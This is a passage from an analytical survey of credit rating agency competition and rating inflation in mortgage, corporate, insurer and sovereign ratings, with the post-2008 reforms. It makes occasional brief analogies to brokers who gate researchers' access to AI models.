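Moody's and S&P narrowed the gap between them by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed a AAA layer 10 points larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7 points further above its own model than it otherwise would have. When S&P's model allowed the larger layer by the same amount, Moody's went about 3.5 points further above its own. Once the crisis came and there were no new deals to win, the old disagreements returned, and S&P cut its ratings further than Moody's did on the deals whose assets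 it had originally thought riskier than Moody's had.

This evidence has gaps. Moody's did not disclose its model's output, so Griffin and colleagues rebuilt it from published documents and could not check the result. S&P's ratings also tended to follow Moody's when S&P's model was the more generous of the two, which catering alone does not predict. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks designed many deals around Moody's model, but concede that other interpretations are possible. Still, it is hard to see why honest corrections would track a rival's leniency and then predict downgrades. A rule requiring researchers to get approval from two access brokers would fail in the same way if each broker could learn the other's decision and feared losing the client.

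*Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared mortgage securities sold by large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers got a greater share of each deal rated AAA, and the prices of their securities fell further when the market turned, mainly among those issued from 2004 to 2006. This pattern is consistent with agencies favouring the clients they most wanted to keep. Large issuers may instead have had worse loans that the agencies failed to spot, but investors seem to have noticed a problem. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that buyers had demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities during the boom, even those rated AAA. By contrast, Griffin and colleagues could not detect any effect on yields from the additions to CDO ratings.

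### Bad incentives or bad models

The rival explanation is that the agencies made an honest mistake about housing. Their models did not properly allow for house prices falling across the whole country at once, and CDOs built from mortgage securities magnified the error because rating them meant applying a similar calculation a second time. On this view, the ratings would have collapsed no matter who paid for them.

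Moody's recorded 36,880 downgrades of structured securities in less than nine months of 2008, by an average of 5.6 notches. Issuers also paid for corporate ratings, yet when the 2001–2002 recession led to downgrades of 30% of corporate bonds, the average cut was only 1.8 notches. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009), a study of 735 CDOs, traces the losses primarily to poor mortgages from 2006 and 2007, but also finds that the bank behind a deal made a difference.

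The error was foreseeable. In 2003 two credit risk specialists, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, warned that the models in use did not account for how a single economic shock could hit many borrowers together. Moody's changed its method for some CDOs soon afterwards because their pools were so concentrated in housing. Arturo Cifuentes, a CDO expert, later told the Senate that the new assumptions looked more relaxed than the old ones, though he called his calculation inconclusive.

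A rating agency can also gain business from an error in its model, so the two accounts are hard to separate. For CDOs backed by corporate debt, S&P at one time assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called this implausible and said it was no surprise that S&P dominated the market. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put securities from 18 deals under review, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. S&P may have believed its assumption when it adopted it, but banks still had good reason to bring their deals to S&P, and S&P had a commercial reason to be slow in finding the mistake.

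No study divides the losses between the two accounts, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Cordell, Huang and Williams put the eventual losses on CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities at about two thirds of the amount issued. Suppose a $100 million deal had an $80 million AAA layer and lost $66 million. The layers below would absorb $20 million, and AAA investors would lose the other $46 million. If the agency had kept to its model and its own default standard, the AAA layer would have been about 15 percentage points smaller, based on Griffin and Tang's averages across all types of CDO. AAA investors would then have lost $31 million, about a third less, and investors who knew they were buying something riskier would have borne the other $15 million.

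On these figures, about a third of the AAA losses came from the agencies' departures from their own rules, and most of the rest came from bad assumptions about the assets. Incentives could account for more than a third, since competition may have kept lenient assumptions in the models and easy ratings helped finance the bad mortgages. They could also account for less, because some of the additions may have been sincere. Shopping among honest opinions explains the least, since few securities had only one rating. Bad models can explain the depth of the collapse, but not why an agency overrode its own model when a rival's was more generous, or used easier assumptions in the department that won the business.

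## New rating agencies in corporate, insurer and sovereign ratings

Corporate bonds offer a cleaner test of how a new competitor affects rating standards than mortgage securities, where Fitch had a substantial share of the market from early on. Fitch was founded in 1913 but remained much smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in rating financial institutions, in 1997 and bought two smaller rivals in 2000. Its share of bond ratings in the median American industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. If competition lowers standards, Moody's and S&P should have become more generous in the industries where Fitch grew most.

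### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this prediction with about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006. They measured competition as Fitch's share of the ratings issued in each industry and year. Between the first and second halves of the period, that share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. They used the ratings of Moody's and S&P as outcomes, so generous ratings from Fitch could not directly affect the results.

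An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. The figure fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its accounts. By that smaller estimate, Fitch's growth in real estate would have raised the ratings of about a fifth of real estate companies by one notch. The increase was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have more to gain from a good rating.

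The grades also matched bond prices less well. Yields should follow grades more closely when the grades contain more information. The difference in yield between one notch and the next was about a third smaller when Fitch's share was at its 75th percentile than at its 25th.

The third outcome was default within three years. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had 31%. The estimated gap between the two groups' default rates fell from about 2.1 percentage points to 0.6.

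An average rise of a tenth or a fifth of a notch seems too small to make ratings so much worse at predicting default, unless the increases went mainly to a few risky companies. There is some sign of this in the result for indebted companies. The estimate may also exaggerate the damage, because it rests on few defaults. Becker and Milbourn had only 186 in their sample, and S&P had rated just 40 of the defaulting companies investment grade three years earlier.

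Rating shopping cannot easily explain these changes. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer that dislikes a rating can withhold the fee but cannot hide the rating. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations.

### Competition or differences between industries

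Fitch's share did not vary at random across industries, so something else may have raised both its share and the grades. Suppose property companies began signing longer leases, which made their income steadier in a way their accounts did not show. Moody's and S&P would rightly raise their grades. If the same change drew new investors who wanted a third opinion, Fitch's share would rise too, and competition would appear to have raised the grades when it had not.

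Becker and Milbourn's method removes some misleading patterns of this kind by accounting for permanent differences between industries, such as utilities always being safer than retailers, and for anything that affected every industry in the same year. It does not automatically account for a change over time in one industry. The huge number of ratings helps less than it seems to, because Fitch's share has only one value per industry per year. With 24 industries and 12 years, that gives fewer than 300 values, and those for the same industry in consecutive years tend to be similar.

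Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the pattern and attributed it to differences between industries that researchers cannot observe directly. Once they controlled for those differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The effect also disappeared when they left out regulated firms, according to Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*

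Becker and Milbourn had anticipated part of this objection. They found that Fitch's growth did not follow an industry's borrowing, its profitability or the number of ratings issued there. They also replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its 1995 position, assuming that its share in every industry would move in a straight line towards about 35% by 2006. Its share would rise by 2.3 points a year in an industry where it started at 10%, and by half a point where it started at 30%. Events after 1995 could not affect the differences between these forecasts, and the estimated effect on ratings was larger when they were used. But the method works only if the industries where Fitch started small were not heading for better ratings anyway, which is close to the point in dispute. Becker and Milbourn advise against reading much into the size of these estimates.

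Their result for indebted companies is harder to dismiss because it comes from comparing companies in the same industry and year. A trend that helped a whole industry equally could not produce it, although one that particularly helped heavy borrowers could.

Evidence from elsewhere mostly supports Becker and Milbourn. Vu and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which DBRS responded to S&P's growing market share by issuing more favourable and less informative corporate ratings. A 2023 study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *market power and credit ratings globally and japan*, compared companies across many countries and found that global agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power. However, a laboratory experiment by Rabanal and Rud, which tested the model of Bolton and colleagues, found that competition reduced the incentive to inflate ratings, partly because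 fees fell. Competition probably did loosen corporate rating standards somewhat, but the American evidence cannot rule out that it had no effect on rating levels.

### Whether issuers went to Fitch for better grades

Issuers could not hide the opinions of Moody's and S&P, but they could add a third. For years Fitch rated companies only on request, and its ratings were higher on average. In 1995 it told issuers that it would start rating many of them without being asked, partly to correct the "misperception" that it was more generous.

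Under some rules, a third rating could help a bond issuer but never hurt it. Until July 2005, the Lehman Brothers bond index classified a bond by the lower of its grades from Moody's and S&P. It then switched to the middle of the three grades from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which can never be below the lower of the first two. International bank capital rules worked similarly. Mählmann's *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?* gives the example of a company with an A from S&P and a Baa1 from Moody's, one step below the A grades. An AA-minus from Fitch would halve the weight that a bank must give the company's debt when calculating how much capital it needs.

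Mählmann examined 15,709 yearly observations of American issuers that both Moody's and S&P rated between 1999 and 2004. Fitch had also rated 3,268 of them. He predicted what grade Fitch would have given the others and found that issuers were more likely to have a Fitch rating when it compared favourably with their Moody's and S&P ratings.

Mählmann found that issuers that obtained a given Fitch grade defaulted significantly more often than issuers that would have received the same grade but never asked for one. He concluded that Fitch had lowered its standard for selected clients. If Fitch had only been correcting mistakes by Moody's and S&P, which would be harmless, the first group should have defaulted no more often than the second. The comparison depends on his predictions of grades that Fitch never issued, and only 47 of the issuers with a Fitch rating defaulted.

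Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, whose work Becker and Milbourn summarise, rejected the shopping explanation for 2002 to 2008. They agreed that Fitch's grades were higher, but found that investors did not accept lower yields when Fitch added a better grade. Nor were Fitch's grades higher at the investment-grade line, where a better one would be most valuable. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, since Mählmann also found no special demand for Fitch's grades from issuers just below that line. He found more demand where the grades from Moody's and S&P put a bond in two different categories for insurance regulation. Issuers may therefore have sought a higher grade to satisfy a rule, even though few investors accepted lower yields because of it.

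### A stricter entrant in insurer ratings

Raymond McDaniel of Moody's warned the SEC in 2002 that new agencies had historically attracted issuers by offering higher ratings, but S&P had recently done the opposite in rating the financial strength of American insurers, meaning their ability to pay claims. A.M. Best had been the only significant agency in that market for decades when S&P entered in the late 1980s. S&P had full ratings on only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and more than 250 by the end of the decade.

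Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, explain why a new agency could attract clients by being stricter. A sole agency does best by grouping companies into broad grades, so the better companies in each grade look no safer than the worse ones. Suppose one grade covers ten insurers whose yearly chances of failure run from 0.1% to 1% in equal steps. A customer who knows only the grade will treat each as having the average chance, 0.55%. If a second agency gives its equivalent grade only to insurers at 0.5% or below, the average in that group is 0.3%. An insurer with a true chance of 0.2% then looks safer and can charge more for its policies, which it could not do if the second agency gave its grade to all ten.

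To test this, Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. For a comparable grade, S&P required a lower chance of insolvency than A.M. Best did. The insurers that bought a second rating were also better than average for their A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best responded to the new competition by disclosing more information. The finding that S&P was stricter depends on how accurate the insolvency estimates were, but the explanation also fits the kind of insurer that sought a second rating.

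The insurers that S&P rated chose it and paid for their own ratings, just as bond issuers do, but they had customers who cared about an insurer's strength. Companies buying large, specially written policies usually insist on a highly rated insurer, and brokers often refuse to recommend one that A.M. Best grades below A-minus. Households buying car or home insurance care less because state guarantee funds protect them, so a strict grade would have been much harder to sell to an insurer that served only households.

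### An agency that investors paid

Egan-Jones entered corporate ratings as an agency paid by investors, but it now also sells private ratings of debt to companies that borrow from insurers. Vu and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Xia found that the quality of S&P's corporate ratings improved after Egan-Jones arrived. Becker and Milbourn found the opposite with competition from Fitch in the same broad market.

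A plausible reason is who paid each agency. An issuer unhappy with S&P could seek an easier rating by taking its business to Fitch, but not to Egan-Jones, which earned its money from investors' subscriptions. Egan-Jones could still damage S&P's reputation by publishing a lower rating that later proved right.

Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, whom institutional investors pay indirectly for their recommendations. Analysts also make short-term forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years. Some of the benefit may therefore come from quick feedback rather than from how analysts are paid.

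### Fitch and DBRS in government ratings

In sovereign ratings, which grade governments as borrowers, the growth of one agency was associated with higher standards at established agencies, and the growth of another with lower standards. Vu and colleagues studied 132 countries between 2000 and 2016. They compared each agency's share of the ratings in six world regions with its rivals' grades the following year, adjusting for economic conditions and permanent differences between countries.

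| Growth in regional share (one standard deviation) | Moody's grades | S&P's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch, 6.3 percentage points | 1.6 notches higher | 1.0 notch higher |
| DBRS, 4.5 percentage points | 0.5 notches lower | 0.3 notches lower |

This tightening came even though DBRS itself graded leniently. Its grades for the same countries were up to a third of a notch higher than those of the other three agencies, and they rose further where Moody's had a larger share. Vu and colleagues suggest that Moody's and S&P saw Fitch as a serious rival for clients and matched its appeal, but responded to DBRS by protecting their own reputations, which undermined DBRS's credibility. Rating a government can bring an agency more than that government's fee, because agencies normally rate a country's government before its companies. S&P's 24 first-time government ratings between 2000 and 2018 led to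 first ratings for 141 banks and companies.

Among governments that paid S&P, its grades rose with Fitch's share, as would be expected if S&P was catering to clients. S&P tightened its grades in response to DBRS for paying and non-paying governments alike. But most of the governments that S&P rated without payment were rich countries such as Germany and Australia, whose grades had little room to rise.

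Timing could also explain the DBRS result. DBRS expanded its coverage in Europe during the debt crisis after 2010, when the larger agencies were cutting European governments' grades. The study's adjustments for debt, growth and budget deficits should account for some of this overlap, but they may not account for a region-wide loss of confidence. The result is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate tightening than the contrast in the table suggests.

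Portugal's case shows why a government might value a lenient agency regardless of its reputation. At one stage, DBRS was the only agency that still rated Portugal investment grade. Because the European Central Bank (ECB) accepted DBRS's ratings, banks could keep using Portuguese bonds as collateral for central bank loans, and the bonds stayed eligible for ECB purchases.

### Why strictness sold in one market and leniency in another

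Who pays the entrant matters, but it does not explain all of these cases. Issuers did not pay Egan-Jones, so they could not move their business to it, which is consistent with the improvement at S&P. But when S&P entered the insurance market, insurers chose and paid it even though it set a tougher standard than A.M. Best. They did so because their own customers could tell a demanding rating from an easy one and would pay more for insurance from a company with the demanding one.

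A third bond rating was worth having mainly if it was higher than the first two, and Portugal needed one accepted agency to keep its rating above a threshold. A stricter newcomer is of no use to such clients. Established agencies may respond to a lenient entrant by defending their reputations, as they perhaps did with DBRS, but they don't always. In commercial mortgage bonds, both they and the entrants loosened their standards.

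An access broker could attract clients with stricter standards, as S&P did with insurers, only if its approval got them something a more lenient broker's did not, such as deeper access or a faster decision from the developer.

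## Commercial mortgage ratings and the reforms after 2008

After 2008, American and European lawmakers tried several ways to make structured finance ratings more reliable. Commercial mortgage bonds are a good place to see the results. These bonds pool loans on offices, shops, hotels and apartment blocks, and banks divide them into layers as they do home loan securities. The market recovered after the crash, new rating agencies entered, and by the mid-2010s seven or eight agencies were competing to rate the bonds.

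### A fee for the preliminary opinion

Before the crisis, shopping for ratings cost banks almost nothing because agencies charged only if a bank hired them. In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded Moody's, S&P and Fitch to charge for the initial review whether or not the bank used the rating. *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (Mondo Visione, 2008) adds that the agencies would disclose every deal submitted to them. Investors could then see when an issuer had asked for a rating but not used it.

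An agency has less reason to inflate ratings if it keeps its fee whether or not the bank likes its rating, but CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* describes the upfront payments as partial. If a quarter of a $500,000 fee came upfront, an agency would still lose $375,000 by proposing a grade that the bank disliked. The disclosures would probably have done more to reduce rating shopping.

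Neither measure had a real trial. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, the agreement covered only bonds backed by non-prime home loans and ran for 42 months, and the agencies had six months to implement it. The market for those bonds had already collapsed, and the agencies later said they had not been rating new deals. The agreement had expired by the time Cuomo's successor began examining whether the agencies had complied, and an official told CBS News that there appeared to have been little effort to monitor compliance.

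The agreement did not cover commercial mortgage bonds. In November 2014, issuers of those bonds still invited up to six agencies to review a pool of loans before choosing among them, as Brooks (2014) reported from Morningstar, a newer agency that competed for the work.

### Access to deal data and controls inside the agencies

The SEC tried to make inflated ratings easier for rivals to expose. Under Rule 17g-5, which it extended to structured finance in 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a deal must post the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website open to other recognised agencies. An agency that was not hired could then publish its own rating and embarrass a lenient competitor. To discourage agencies from using the information without publishing ratings, the rule says that an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them.

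The system is weak because nobody pays for the extra rating. The agency would have to analyse thousands of pages at its own expense, and a harsh grade might annoy a bank it hoped to work for. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*, SEC staff found some agencies publishing unsolicited commentary on rivals' ratings, but commentary is less than a competing grade. The SEC devoted a panel of its 2013 *Credit Ratings Roundtable* to whether the system was effective.

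The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, requires rating agencies to report each year on their internal controls, disclose their methods and publish the accuracy of their past ratings. It also allows the SEC to suspend an agency's recognition for a class of securities if its ratings of that class prove inaccurate. The SEC opened an Office of Credit Ratings in June 2012 to oversee compliance with these rules. In August 2014, the SEC barred anyone who sells an agency's services from helping to set its ratings or criteria.

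These provisions were meant to stop business considerations from influencing analysis. In early examinations, the staff found that one or more agencies had too little oversight of new rating methods to keep them independent of concerns about market share. Such controls may stop a sales manager from pressuring an analyst, but they are less likely to stop senior managers from noticing that a strict method loses business.

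### The proposal to assign the rater

Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that gives a structured deal its initial rating. Because the agency would not depend on the issuer for the job, it would lose nothing by being strict. The issuer could still buy additional ratings, but it could not hide the assigned one.

The Senate adopted the idea, but the final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study it first. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC then had to implement the system unless it determined that an alternative would serve investors better. But the Act set no deadline for doing so and left the SEC to judge what rules were necessary.

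The SEC's staff published the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012, and the Commission expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the study considered an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5, and other ways of paying for ratings. The staff recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss these options. The SEC held the roundtable on May 14, 2013, and no assignment system followed.

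The proposal faced serious objections. If a board assigned deals at random, an accurate agency would get no more work than a careless one, so the board would need a way to reward accuracy. Accuracy would be hard to judge, because years can pass with few defaults among highly rated bonds. Investors might also mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement. None of these objections shows that issuers should choose the agency instead, and a later experiment in India directly tested assigning auditors to factories.

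### Rotation and second ratings in Europe

A 2013 European Union regulation tried to weaken the ties between issuers and rating agencies by limiting how long they could work together. Issuers of re-securitisations (securities built from other securitisations, as many CDOs were) could use the same agency for new deals for no more than four years, and then had to wait before hiring it again. An agency has less reason to fear losing a client that it will have to give up anyway.

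The rotation rule applied to almost nothing, because European banks had largely stopped making such securities after the crisis, and from 2019 the EU prohibited most new ones. Under rotation, the issuer also still chooses the replacement agency, and an agency that hopes to be rehired after its waiting period still has a reason to please the issuer.

For structured finance generally, the regulation requires issuers to obtain ratings from two independent agencies. This prevents an issuer from showing investors just one favourable opinion. It gives less protection if the agencies match each other's leniency, as Moody's and S&P appear to have done with CDOs before 2008. The regulation also asks issuers that hire two or more agencies to consider hiring one with less than a tenth of the market. This helps newcomers, but it is useful only if they are at least as strict as the established agencies.

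### New agencies in commercial mortgage bonds

An issuer of commercial mortgage bonds in effect holds an auction among rating agencies. It asks each agency how large a cushion the AAA layer would need, then hires some of them and builds the deal to satisfy the strictest of those it hired (Chu 2013, *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation*).

Suppose three agencies require cushions of 20%, 22% and 25% on a $1 billion deal, and the bank wants two ratings. It hires the two more lenient agencies, uses a cushion of 22% and sells $780 million of AAA bonds. The strictest agency earns nothing. If it lowers its requirement to 21%, it wins the job from the agency that asked for 22%, and the bank can sell another $10 million as AAA. In both cases, investors see that two agencies agree but don't see the opinion of whichever agency is strictest.

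New rating agencies seem to have pushed standards down after the crisis. Flynn and Ghent (2016), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that these entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies. The difference was largest for interest-only securities, which receive the interest left over after the other layers have received theirs. The established agencies also became more generous in product types where entrants gained more market share. Flynn and Ghent call this evidence suggestive, although they used measures of market share that the established agencies' own ratings could not have affected. They also found that the established agencies gave higher ratings where there was more rating shopping.

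In the years studied, inflating ratings would have brought in relatively little extra fee income, which should have made it less tempting. But the established agencies had very poor reputations after the 2008 crisis, so they also had less reputation to lose by inflating ratings.

Banks started dropping Moody's from commercial mortgage deals in 2013 after it demanded more protection for investors, according to Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P*. A Barclays analysis in Asset Securitization Report's *CMBS Sponsors Avoid Big 3 Raters for BBB Tranches* found that when all three large agencies tightened their criteria, issuers kept them for the safest layers but increasingly hired newer agencies for the riskier ones.

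Moody's later eased its criteria for bonds backed by loans to a single borrower, accepting more debt against a property for the same rating. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reports that critics saw the change as an attempt to win business in a market that S&P and Morningstar had dominated. Moody's answered that such bonds had rarely defaulted, and both explanations may be right.

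Ratings may still have been better than before the crash. *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* (2019) fitted a model of the auction to commercial mortgage ratings and found an important distortion in issuers' favour, which shrank after the crisis. This is compatible with Flynn and Ghent's result, because standards could have been stricter than in 2007 and still have loosened where entrants gained market share.

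National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis* reports that the share of securitized commercial mortgages behind on payments rose from 2.3% in April 2020 to 10.3% in June. This rise is weak evidence that ratings had been inflated, because the pandemic closed hotels and shops and would have hurt many soundly rated deals as well.

### How S&P regained lost business

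One episode comes close to an experiment on what an agency does when it loses its clients. It involved "fusion" deals, which mix a few large commercial mortgages with many small ones and made up about a third of the market. When agencies rate these deals, they use an important ratio, a property's annual income divided by its annual loan payments. A building that earns $1.2 million a year and owes $1 million in payments has a ratio of 1.2. If an agency assumes payments of only $900,000, the ratio rises to 1.33, so the loan looks safer and the deal needs a smaller cushion against losses.

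In December 2010, S&P changed an assumption behind this ratio, which tended to reduce the cushion. Its reports to investors still showed ratios calculated the old way. After investors asked questions, S&P announced a review on July 27, 2011, and the next day withdrew its ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. The sale failed, which angered issuers and investors. Nobody hired S&P to rate another fusion deal for more than a year.

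In September 2012 S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion over the size of the cushion. Some investors considered the criteria lenient. JPMorgan hired S&P within weeks, but it also hired three other agencies for the same deal, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P.

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same layers. This controls for differences in quality between deals, because the agencies are rating the same pool of loans. The sample contained 3,678 ratings from 153 fusion deals between 2008 and 2014, and S&P rated 32 of the deals.

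Before July 2011, S&P had not disagreed with Moody's or Fitch on the rating of any layer. Afterwards, its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average. When Baghai and Becker excluded layers that every agency had rated AAA, the gap was between a fifth and a quarter of a notch, roughly as if S&P had raised one rating in four or five by a full notch. S&P's ratings of other commercial mortgage bonds, where it had kept its clients, did not change relative to its rivals'.

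The increase was about 0.14 notches for issuers with a large share of the market and only 0.03 for smaller ones, which is consistent with S&P courting important clients. Baghai and Becker report a similar contrast between large and small deals, but the evidence for it is weaker. In one of their two calculations, the estimates were nearly the same (0.14 and 0.13), and the one for small deals was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

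S&P recovered part of its business. Compared with its rivals and its own earlier share, its share of deals was 70 percentage points lower during the lockout and 43 points lower afterwards. Baghai and Becker can't show that higher ratings caused the recovery, since S&P may also have changed its prices. They also couldn't check the ratings against defaults, because none of the deals from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted when they wrote. Perhaps S&P's new method was accurate and its rivals were too harsh, but it would then be a coincidence that S&P raised its ratings only in the market that had stopped hiring it.

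The comparison has two other limits. Banks issued almost no fusion deals from mid-2008 to mid-2010, so the perfect agreement beforehand is based on fewer deals than the dates imply. The comparison also covers only layers that S&P and at least one of the other two agencies rated. If a bank used S&P because Moody's and Fitch had both demanded too large a cushion, the comparison leaves out that deal and misses the disagreement. This may matter most outside fusion deals. S&P rated 75% of single-borrower deals in 2014, when Moody's and Fitch required larger cushions for them, according to Financial Advisor.

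### The SEC's case against S&P

In January 2015 the SEC (2015) announced its first enforcement actions against a major rating firm. It found that S&P had told investors it was using one method while using another to rate six deals and give preliminary ratings to two more. S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million, plus $19 million to New York and Massachusetts, and to stop rating fusion deals for a year. It also made certain admissions about the 2011 ratings.

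A separate SEC order concerned S&P's attempt to win back clients in 2012. S&P had published an article claiming that bonds rated under its new criteria could survive losses like those of the Great Depression, but the research relied on flawed assumptions and on data from decades after the worst losses. The analyst who wrote the original study complained that colleagues had turned it into a "sales pitch". S&P retracted the article without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A third order concerned residential mortgage bonds. When monitoring old ratings of these bonds, S&P had used a less conservative assumption than its published criteria allowed. S&P had reported the problem itself, and the SEC reduced the penalty.

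The $42 million S&P paid over the 2011 ratings consisted of $6.2 million in returned gains, $800,000 in interest and a $35 million penalty, according to NYU's database of enforcement cases. If $6.2 million was the whole gain, having to pay $42 million would deter a repeat only if the chance of being caught was above about 15%. The year without fusion business would lower that threshold, as would any damage to S&P's reputation.

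The SEC punished S&P for the gap between its published methods and its actual ones, though SEC officials spoke of a "race to the bottom". An agency that openly adopts a lenient method and follows it does not create such a gap. By law the SEC may not dictate how strict a rating method should be, so its enforcement can make an agency represent its standard accurately without preventing that standard from falling.

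Fusion deals are a fair test of only some of the reforms. S&P's conduct in 2011 and 2012 came after the liability provisions took effect in July 2010 but before the SEC completed its rules on internal controls, which might have prevented some of it.

### What greater liability did

Agencies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings are opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or had recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most suits failed before trial. Under Dodd-Frank, an investor can proceed by showing that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to bring claims.

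Another provision went further by making agencies liable as experts, much like auditors, for ratings that appear in the official documents of a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Asset-backed securities could not be sold without ratings in those documents, so that market froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for structured finance. The harshest form of liability therefore never applied to the kind of bond that had prompted it, and agencies avoided it in corporate bonds by keeping their ratings out of the documents.

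Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested how the surviving provisions affected corporate ratings between 2006 and 2012. Agencies are much more likely to be sued for a high rating on a bond that defaults than for a low rating on one that is repaid. They could therefore protect themselves by giving all issuers lower ratings, whether or not their analysis had improved.

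That is largely what Dimitrov and colleagues found. Other things equal, the odds that a bond was rated speculative were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. If 30% of bonds had been speculative before, about 34% would be afterwards. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. On average, a downgrade lowered a company's bond price by 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% after it, and its share price by 2.46% before and 1.25% after. If agencies were downgrading partly to protect themselves, investors were right to treat each downgrade as weaker evidence that a company's credit had worsened.

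Dimitrov and colleagues' measure of accuracy is less convincing. They counted a false warning whenever a speculative bond did not default within a year, and found that the odds of a false warning rose by a factor of 1.84. But if 4% of speculative bonds default in a typical year, the other 96% count as false warnings even if every grade is right. False warnings also rise when the economy recovers, as it did after 2010. The researchers adjusted for economic conditions and found no similar change around the 2001 recession in industries where Fitch was small. Their results were also strongest in those industries, where Moody's and S&P had the most future profit to protect. The shift towards caution is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

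The Act also hurt borrowers. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reports that low-rated companies reduced their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies.

Dimitrov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to structured finance, and S&P's behaviour in fusion deals suggests that they don't. Two years after the Act increased its liability, S&P adopted criteria for these deals that made its ratings more generous than its rivals'. A distant risk of being sued may matter less to an agency that has no clients in a market than to one with a steady business to protect. Liability could also make an access broker too cautious, because a hospital attacked with a model's help might sue the broker for approving the attacker, while a biologist wrongly refused access would probably have no claim.

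### The issuer's choice of agency

Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, which made a favourable rating less valuable. *The Game Changer* found that, after the Act, companies near the investment-grade line became less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch. Third ratings also had much less effect on borrowing costs for companies that Moody's and S&P had placed on opposite sides of the line. However, state insurance regulators continued to use ratings, including some that agencies never published.

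Issuers could still choose their agency under every reform that took effect. Liability, internal controls and disclosure made some kinds of leniency riskier for the agency, and Rule 17g-5 let its rivals inspect the deal, but a bank that disliked a strict opinion could still hire another agency. Under the New York agreement, banks would have had to pay for doing so, and investors would have been informed. In Europe, issuers had to hire a second agency or occasionally replace an old one, but they chose the new agency themselves. Only Franken's board would have taken the initial choice away from issuers, and the SEC never created it.

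## Private ratings for American life insurers, 2018 to 2026

Rating agencies could go back to charging investors, as S&P did for corporate bonds until 1974, but this would make them stricter only if investors wanted accurate ratings. American life insurers often have more to gain from generous ones. Between 2018 and 2025, their holdings of privately rated bonds grew about tenfold, to roughly $480 billion.

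### From a private letter to a capital charge

Only the issuer and a few investors, such as the insurer buying the bond, see a private letter rating. Accounts differ on who pays for it. *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), treats the insurer as the payer, whereas ThinkAdvisor (2025) describes issuers getting these letters through a simpler and cheaper process than a public rating. Sometimes the distinction hardly matters because, as analysts at Moody's noted, some of the asset managers that create these bonds also own the insurers that buy them.

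A bond's rating helps determine how much capital an insurer needs. Capital here means assets beyond what the insurer owes its customers. American states regulate insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC converts each bond's rating into a capital charge, a percentage of the bond's value on the insurer's books. It treats private and public ratings alike.

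The NAIC has its own analysts in its Securities Valuation Office, but since 2004 it has exempted most rated bonds from their review to save labour. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) explains that under this "filing exemption", a rating from any agency registered with the SEC normally becomes the NAIC's designation automatically. More than 152,000 securities received their designations this way in 2024.

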